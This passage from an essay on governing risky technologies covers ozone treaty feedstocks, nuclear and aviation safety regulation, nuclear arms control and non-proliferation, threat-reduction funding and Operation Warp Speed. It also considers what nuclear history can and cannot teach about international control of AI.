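Chemists have replaced CFCs several times over, and each replacement has brought a problem of its own.

| Chemicals | Advantage | Remaining harm | Treatment under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Neither flammable nor poisonous | Destroy ozone and warm the planet | Ban since 2010, except as ingredients |
| HCFCs | Destroy less ozone | Still destroy some | Small amounts allowed in developing countries until 2040 |
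| HFCs | Do not destroy ozone | Warm the planet strongly | Gradual reduction under a 2016 amendment |
| HFOs | Break down quickly, so cause little warming | Often made from a chemical that destroys ozone | No limit |

The last problem comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making something else. When governments wrote the treaty, they expected about 0.5% of these chemicals to escape and expected factories to need less of them over time.

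Leakage and feedstock use have both been higher than expected. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6% and find that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Some of the growth comes from the newest refrigerants and some from plastics, including one used in electric car batteries. If the leaks continue, ozone-destroying chemicals over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066.

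The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, quoted by MIT, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system". The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that treaty members discussed the problem for hours without reaching a decision.

These new harms are much smaller than the old one. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Newman and colleagues cite an estimate that unrestrained growth would have added 0.8 to 1.6 watts of heating per square metre by 2010. The upper end is close to the effect of all the carbon dioxide that people had added by then. The treaty also gave governments a ready way to deal with HFCs. WMO counts 164 parties to the 2016 amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

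### Nuclear power's layers of protection

Unlike CFCs, which damage the ozone layer through ordinary use, a nuclear reactor does very little harm unless something goes badly wrong. Engineers assume that parts will fail, so they put several barriers between the fuel and the public. In a typical plant, metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a reinforced concrete building surrounds the vessel. Spare pumps and generators can keep the fuel cool if the main ones stop. Operators train for emergencies, and officials can evacuate people living nearby if everything else fails.

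At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of the fuel melted but the containment building held. *Social Control of Technological Risks* projects zero deaths from the accident. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building. Its toll is put at roughly 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths among about five million exposed people, or less than one death per thousand. Other estimates differ because they count other populations and make different assumptions about the effects of very small doses. One estimate for the whole of Europe reached about 16,000 deaths.

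At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Projected radiation deaths among the public are close to zero, but Parson attributes roughly 50 deaths of ill and elderly people to the evacuation. The true figure is probably much higher. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, including years of displacement and interrupted medical care, though not all of those deaths were due to the reactors.

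Fukushima also showed that a single event can defeat several layers of safety at once. Suppose a plant has three backup generators in its basement, and each fails to start in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one emergency in a million. But if a flood disables all three in one emergency in a thousand, they fail together about a thousand times as often, and adding a fourth generator in the same basement would hardly help.

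Safety also depends on operators learning from each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they realised a bad accident at one plant could close them all.

### Whether the rules cost more lives than they saved

Many critics of nuclear regulation accept that the plants are safe but object to the cost. AI Impacts holds that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of capacity cut the cost by a constant fraction, as later happened with solar panels. From about 1970, regulations and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. Coal and gas plants generated electricity that reactors might have supplied, and people died from the smoke.

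AI Impacts also says regulators might let this happen because the public blames them for approving something dangerous, but hardly ever for a useful plant that was never built.

The argument holds only if having less nuclear power causes more deaths, higher costs are the reason there was less of it, and safety rules caused those higher costs.

There is good evidence that having less nuclear power causes deaths. American coal plants generated about 1,850 terawatt-hours in 2010, so the 13,200 deaths that Parson cites come to about seven per terawatt-hour. A large reactor generates around eight terawatt-hours a year, so using one to replace coal would save about 57 lives a year, or 2,300 over 40 years if coal stayed as dirty as it was in 2010.

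Closures provide more direct evidence. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the lost power. In Japan, electricity prices rose after the reactors shut down, and people heated their homes less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to this, far more than the radiation caused. But in both countries the harm came from shutting down existing reactors, not from rules about how to build them safely.

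The claim that cost was the obstacle is partly right. American power companies cancelled many reactors in the 1970s because of rising costs, but also because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. Some of these cancellations came years before Three Mile Island.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the concrete and steel building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation can also raise soft costs, for instance when a rule changes midway through construction and workers have to redo finished work. But a 2016 comparison by Lovering, Yip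 and Nordhaus found that costs had fallen in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors. Companies there built the same few designs repeatedly.

American regulators could probably have achieved similar safety for much less money with more stable rules and standard designs. That is a good argument for better regulation, but a weaker one for leaving safety to the builders, because nobody knows how many accidents the rules prevented. An accident can also lead governments to close other reactors. After Fukushima, Germany sped up its closures and Japan shut down its reactors. If looser rules had allowed a comparable accident in the United States, frightened voters might have forced more plants to close than cheaper construction had added.

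### How flying became safe

Aviation has a better record and far more data. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures the risk as the chance that a passenger boarding a randomly chosen airline flight will be killed. Worldwide, that chance fell about 97%, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, instruments and training account for much of the drop. Regulators made sure that airlines that might have skimped on these improvements adopted them too.

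An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer has to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could cause one is extremely unlikely, which usually means a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

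Test flights cannot establish a risk this low. After 5,000 hours without a disaster, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/5,000 per hour, which is 600,000 times too high. Engineers therefore test components and calculate how they might fail together. If one sensor fails every 100,000 hours on average, two independent sensors should both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The accuracy of these calculations depends on how completely the engineers have listed the possible failures.

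After a serious accident, investigators look for failures that nobody anticipated. International rules require these investigations, and their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

Aviation accidents are too rare and too deadly to be the main source of lessons. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

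Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for honest errors that people report promptly. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the reports can reveal a danger before it kills anyone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Fatal accidents became rarer over decades of this practice, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX then showed its risks.

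Boeing had put larger engines on a 1960s design and wanted airlines to be able to use the new model without expensive pilot retraining. The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let it move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

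In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made the software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX until it crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with the problem while Boeing worked on the software. The agency estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did.

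Failure rates show why relying on a single sensor was so dangerous. If each sensor fails once every 100,000 hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year will have about 100 failures a year that can set off the software. If the software needs two independent sensors to agree, both will fail in the same hour about once in a thousand years. Boeing's eventual repair compares two sensors, which was neither new nor difficult engineering, so the case gives little reason to trust companies to install a fix whenever one exists.

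An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the agency, and the company was trying to meet its schedules and catch up with a rival Airbus aircraft. People who distrust regulators can reasonably call this capture, but they usually want to leave more to the company, which the FAA had already done. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

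The reforms did not fix everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, without killing anyone, because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place.

### What other technologies might lack

Regulators in all three fields could learn from failures that people survived. Scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer long before it became a disaster, and people could record and study minor faults in reactors and aircraft. The companies also had money at stake in safety. DuPont could sell the substitutes, nuclear operators could lose their plants, and airlines could lose their passengers. Finally, the factories, reactors and aircraft makers were few enough for officials to find.

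If a technology has no equivalent of test flights, nobody can measure how often its parts fail, so regulators can't do the calculation that certification depends on. Learning from accidents may also kill too many people. Suppose each accident teaches engineers enough to halve the risk of another. Ten accidents would then make the technology about a thousand times safer. Ten air crashes might kill 1,500 people, at 150 each, while ten accidents with engineered viruses might kill 100 million, at ten million each.

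Banning a technology without known substitutes means giving up its benefits. Companies and customers would fight such a ban harder than DuPont fought the limits on CFCs, and those who broke it would gain more. Poorer countries' agreement would also be harder to buy, because the Multilateral Fund could pay for a different refrigerant only once somebody had invented one.

Some of aviation's methods do not require test flights or substitutes. A government can require companies to report near misses, protect the people who report them and appoint investigators who are independent of the regulator. It can also ensure that the people who approve a design do not work for the company that wants to sell it.

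## Restraining weapons: treaties, safeguards and abandoned programmes

Governments have to rely on security policy to keep dangerous weapons out of other states' hands, because nobody has the kind of authority over a foreign army that lets a regulator ground an unsafe airliner. Sceptics doubt that security policy achieves much.

Sceptics of arms treaties argue that a state that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war to one that kept it, so states will build whatever gives them an advantage and sign treaties only against weapons they don't want. On this view, a good record of compliance doesn't show that a treaty restrained its members, because they would have behaved the same way without it.

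Some history fits this well. Between the world wars, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, but both efforts failed once war began. A 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has held, but armies had little need for them. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports withdrawals from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened.

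Refuting the sceptics requires examples of states that wanted a weapon, could have built it, and held back because of a policy. Nuclear weapons are the best source of such examples because so many states have considered building them.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to hand them over to an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer came about and why it failed.

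The first detailed version came from a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement broke down, no country would have a large head start.

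Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much tougher. Permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto over atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

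In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have made it fail. One was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. The Americans wanted it to reveal both before they decided whether to continue.

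Inspection created a second problem, which a better negotiator could not have removed. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have needed to travel widely in the Soviet Union, but their reports would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Less access would have protected the Soviet Union but left the United States exposed to a secret Soviet bomb programme.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take the risk. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin had committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in.

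Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances might have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a more equal balance of military power. The sceptics are therefore right about 1946. But one of the main obstacles was that only one side had the bomb, which made any sequence of steps look unfair, and that obstacle disappeared three years later.

### Kennedy's forecast and the treaty that followed

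By 1963 there were four nuclear powers. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear powers.

| Year | Nuclear powers Kennedy feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons |
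| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India, which tested a device in 1974 |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what would have happened without security policy, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had good reason to stress the danger. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force only in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were six nuclear powers that year instead of ten. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan probably helped by giving those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

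Under the NPT, five countries may keep their nuclear weapons for now but must work towards disarmament and help the other members use nuclear technology peacefully. In return, the other members promise never to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes the Argentine complaint that this was "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members without the bomb must also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

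According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, and it then tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A sceptic would expect this pattern, because states that want the bomb can stay out of the treaty or leave it.

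Iraq and Libya disprove the claim that only states with no interest in the bomb sign the NPT. Both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and neither succeeded. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, since they missed much of the Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Separating the treaty from its members

An ideal experiment would assign NPT membership at random and count how many countries in each group tried to build a bomb. But governments choose whether to join, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types that might. Some never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure or to get nuclear technology, then found that inspections made building it too risky. In the third type, new leaders wanted a bomb that their predecessors had renounced, but expelling the inspectors would have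 revealed their plans. The treaty restrains only the last two types, but all three have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for self-selection. Their unit was the country-year, such as Brazil in 1985. They used a range of characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched very similar country-years in which one country had joined and the other had not.

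CSIS reports that the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference. But matching similar countries can account only for characteristics researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to hide the signs.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments that secretly want a bomb pursue one in 10% of years, and other governments in 0.5%. If the treaty had no effect, the difference between members and non-members would require about 65% of non-members to secretly want a bomb, compared with 7% of members, although the two groups looked alike on paper. A difference that large seems hard to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also suggest that only a large hidden difference could reverse their finding, though a smaller one could still mean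 that they overstate the treaty's effect.

South Korea comes closer to answering the sceptics directly. In the early 1970s its government secretly began work on a bomb. Under heavy American pressure, it ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon after cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea wanted the weapon and had the industry to build one eventually, but held back because of a policy. That policy was mainly pressure from the United States, which it depended on for its defence, and the treaty might have achieved little without that pressure.

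### Locks on the bomb

Governments can also make existing weapons harder to misuse, for instance with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which are called permissive action links.

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases found that sometimes only one American sentry stood between a foreign pilot and a bomb. American weapons engineers could build a coded lock, but many officers feared it would jam, or that the code would not arrive in time during a war. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

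This was good engineering, but the people with the weapons did not want it, so somebody with power over them had to insist. In Britain nobody insisted, and the air force armed its nuclear bombs with a simple key, much like one for a bicycle lock, until it retired the last of them in 1998.

The order left some problems unsolved, as the story about codes set to all zeros suggests. The locks also can't stop a president from starting a war. Nobody knows how many unauthorised explosions they have prevented, because there were none before the locks were introduced either.

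Unlike most military technology, a lock on an enemy's bombs makes both sides safer, so rivals have a reason to share it. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that Cold War agreements came alongside shared safety technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex safety devices required much more trust than sharing simple ones, because the two sides' engineers had to work together more and each side risked revealing more about its own weapons.

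### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has 190 members, but no inspectorate to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

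In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because it already had nuclear weapons. As the sceptics would predict, the Soviet Union cheated on the convention and the United States would have abstained without it.

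The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, almost the same number as the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also has an organisation that inspects them. SIPRI calls it one of the most successful disarmament treaties. By 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013, declared its weapons, and went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors did not prevent this, but they proved it while the war was still going on, whereas the world needed a defector to learn about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

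Repeated inspections can be effective even when each one is likely to fail. If inspectors visit a disguised weapons plant once a year and have a 20% chance of seeing through the disguise each time, they have an 89% chance of discovering the plant within ten years. This assumes that the visits are independent, and the chance would be lower if a disguise that fooled inspectors once were likely to fool them again.

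Biological work is also hard to inspect. A vaccine factory can grow dangerous bacteria in its ordinary tanks and clean the tanks before inspectors arrive, whereas enriching uranium for bombs takes specialised equipment and material that inspectors can weigh and count. Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

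They have since started again, without much success. In 2025 a working group moved from discussing general ideas to drafting a text, but SIPRI reports that procedural disputes prevented it from adopting a final report. The United States also invited other countries to join a project that would use AI to help verify compliance.

### Weapons that nobody built

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds over enemy supply routes from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out the roads with extra rain. In 1976 governments agreed on a convention against hostile environmental modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It doesn't forbid peaceful projects, so it would not stop a well-intentioned government from cooling the planet.

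The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), credits treaties with ending the weather programmes of the Vietnam era. This is doubtful, because the rainmaking flights stopped after journalists and senators had exposed them, four years before governments agreed on the relevant convention. The convention may have discouraged later attempts, but states were giving up a weapon of little proven value, since nobody was sure how much rain the flights had caused.

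This is one of many cases in Maas's survey of technological restraint, the decision not to develop or deploy a technology that one could pursue. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radioactive powder for poisoning people. States also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

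These examples are not equally persuasive. A state that considered a bomb for a few months gave up much less than South Africa, which built six and then dismantled them. Some abandoned weapons have also come back. The United States dropped a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced a successful long flight of one in October 2025. Maas also lists an American plan for missile interceptors in orbit. The government dropped the plan in the 1990s but has since returned to the idea in its Golden Dome project.

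The obvious objection is that states dropped most of these technologies because they were expensive or useless. A ten-gigaton bomb would have been very heavy, and smaller bombs would have been enough for most targets. If so, the list shows that governments sometimes avoid wasting money, but gives no reason to expect them to give up a weapon that works.

Maas accepts that this explains some cases, but gives two replies. First, people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while an unbuilt weapon ends up in a footnote or leaves no public record. There may be many more cases of restraint than anybody has counted. Second, people wrongly assume, in hindsight, that the technologies nobody built could never have worked. In some known cases, the real reason they weren't built seems to have been political infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few it was concern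 about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion.

The second reply is better. If even a few states abandoned something valuable because of a treaty or public pressure, then states do not always put military advantage first. A longer list of cases would not necessarily be stronger evidence, because the unseen ones could include plenty of bad ideas that any sensible government would have dropped. Secrecy also hides violations. In 1985 a survey like this might well have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons.

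Maas does not expect restraint to be easy for advanced AI. States found it easier to hold back when a technology took many years to develop and had no profitable use along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or missing for AI, which companies can sell at every stage of its development.

### Arms control in 2026

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers had less use for the weapons, so treaties weren't the only cause. But treaties let each side check that the other was making its cuts.

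The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads in a year, to 9,745. SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. All nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles kept on high alert.

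New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. At the end of 2025 there was little sign that talks on a new agreement would begin soon, with or without China. SIPRI finds that states have become more secretive about their arsenals, partly because agreements that required them to share information have weakened. The treaties therefore produced information that governments would not otherwise have shared.

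In the late 1940s some American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war. The United States held back, partly because the public was tired of fighting and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, which was a member of the NPT and had no nuclear weapons.

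The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but also led to the end of continuous IAEA monitoring, so outsiders now know less about what Iran is doing. SIPRI thinks the attacks undermined non-proliferation. Other governments may also have noticed that no one has attacked North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now has about 60 warheads.

More governments are turning to nuclear weapons for their defence. DW cites Finland and Sweden, long-standing supporters of disarmament whose policies have changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. The number of nuclear states has not risen since North Korea's first test in 2006, but the agreements and alliances that helped keep it low have weakened.

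### What nuclear history can teach about AI

People who want international control of AI often look to the history of nuclear weapons for a model. Some propose an "IAEA for AI", and others a version of mutual deterrence in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found serious limits to the comparison.

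Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is largely software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect. AI also changes faster than international institutions usually can. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of an atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

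Some researchers think an AI treaty could track computer chips the way nuclear treaties track uranium. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so governments could track them and restrict their sale. One of the works in the review argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. And once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can copy the model without repeating the expensive training, which isn't possible with a bomb.

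Military competition in AI may also be harder to limit than competition in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to retaliate after any attack. This made it easier for the United States and Russia to accept a cap. There is no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful to an army. A country that accepted a limit might therefore always fear that its rival would gain by breaking it.

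Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear history is also a source of ideas about deterrence and stability, and evidence that governments have seriously discussed plans as radical as the Baruch Plan. According to one work in the review, the Soviets rejected that plan because they believed it would preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the NPT only after each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Rivals would probably resist an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead, as the Soviets resisted the Baruch Plan.

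## Public money and the conditions attached to it

As the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, the United States offered to pay for dismantling Soviet weapons. Few treaties provide for such payments. Governments can also fund engineered fixes that nobody would otherwise build in time. And because most scientists depend on grants, governments can set rules for them as a condition of funding.

### Paying a rival to disarm

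The Soviet collapse left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus with the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world. Russia held the rest of the Soviet weapons and could not always pay the people guarding them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend part of the defence budget on the problem, through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The programme mostly supplied equipment and contractors, not cash. Crews cut up bombers and blew up missile silos, and trains took warheads to safer stores. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

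DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gives the totals just before the main agreement with Russia ended.

| | Amount around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Long-range land-based missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
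| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 | 194 |

DTRA also credits the programme with improving security at 24 nuclear storage sites and providing civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, whom other governments might otherwise have hired. In Kazakhstan, the programme paid to demolish an anthrax factory that had belonged to the secret Soviet biological programme.

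Congress gave the Pentagon's programme around $400 million in a typical year, and roughly $9 billion in total by 2013. Counting only the warheads among its achievements, that comes to about $1.2 million per warhead. The total was less than 2% of what the United States spent on its military in 2013.

The programme doesn't deserve credit for every weapon in the table. Russia had already agreed to large cuts in the START treaty, and many of its missiles were due for retirement. "Deactivated" means that crews took a warhead off its missile or out of service, not necessarily that they destroyed it. The case for the programme is strongest in Ukraine, which could not afford to dismantle its missiles and wanted compensation for giving them up.

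Some members of Congress objected that American money let Russia spend its own on new weapons. This objection is strongest for weapons that Russia would have scrapped anyway. If Russia would have paid $100 million to scrap some old submarines, American payment freed that money for other uses. If Russia would have left them rusting in port, American payment removed them without freeing any money.

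A separate deal cost taxpayers little. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as reactor fuel to an American company, which resold it to power stations. Both sides profited, and the deal ran its full term.

The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme had no such commercial basis, and Russia needed it less as its economy recovered. Russian officials also disliked letting Americans into sensitive sites and shielding American contractors from liability. In 2012 Russia declined to renew the agreement, which expired in June 2013. A narrower agreement allowed some nuclear security work to continue, but Russia ended most of it after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations collapsed. The programme continued in other countries and helped destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons.

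### Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

A company developing a vaccine usually tests it on a few people, then on thousands, and builds a large factory only if the results are good. This avoids wasting money but takes time. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to shorten the process for covid vaccines. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, from the US health department (HHS), describes how companies would start industrial production before the trials had finished. This increased "the financial risk, but not the product risk", because a vaccine still had to pass its trials before the public received it.

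An invented example shows why companies would not have taken that risk alone. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, the trial takes six months and the vaccine has a 40% chance of working. Building the factory before the trial ends means a 60% chance of wasting $1 billion, an expected loss of $600 million. If selling the vaccine six months sooner would earn the company an extra $500 million, the expected gain is only $200 million, so the company will wait. But if the epidemic costs the public $50 billion a month and no other vaccine is available, the expected public gain is $120 billion. As with other public goods, most of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it.

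The government also supported several vaccines at once. GAO, which audits spending for Congress, found that Operation Warp Speed chose candidates that worked in different ways. It started with six, two of each of three types. If each had a 30% chance of success and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 88%. If vaccines of the same type always succeeded or failed together, the chance was 66%, and it would have been 30% had all six been of one type.

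The contracts also varied. The health department announced $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in March 2020, before Operation Warp Speed was named. Pfizer took no development money from the American government, but in July it signed an advance purchase agreement worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. The government would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Such a deal costs taxpayers nothing if the vaccine fails, but it helps only companies that can find the money to develop a vaccine, and a smaller company like Moderna needed help much earlier.

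American regulators authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccines generally take ten years or more to develop. By early 2021 the government had committed roughly $19 billion to the companies. Lalani and colleagues later estimated that American public spending on mRNA vaccines, the type both companies made, had reached at least $31.9 billion by March 2022, most of it for buying doses.

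Pfizer finished first without American development money, but it still benefited from public support. Its German partner, BioNTech, had up to €375 million from the German government, both companies built on years of publicly funded research, and they knew that governments would buy the doses. Pfizer might well have developed a vaccine without Operation Warp Speed, but the other vaccines probably would not all have been ready so soon.

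Vaccines are Sarewitz and Nelson's best example of a technological fix, and policy helped make them possible. But even with vaccines available, officials who had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020 reached only about three million. The federal government had planned the manufacturing in detail but left much of the work of vaccinating people to states and hospitals that were already overwhelmed.

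Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 million worldwide in the first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues put the total at about 2.5 million up to 2024. Operation Warp Speed deserves credit only for the lives saved because vaccines arrived sooner, and nobody knows exactly how much sooner. But even the lower estimate suggests the money was well spent. If the programme accounted for only 5% of those 2.5 million lives, it saved 125,000 people at about $150,000 each.

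### Cancelling the next vaccines

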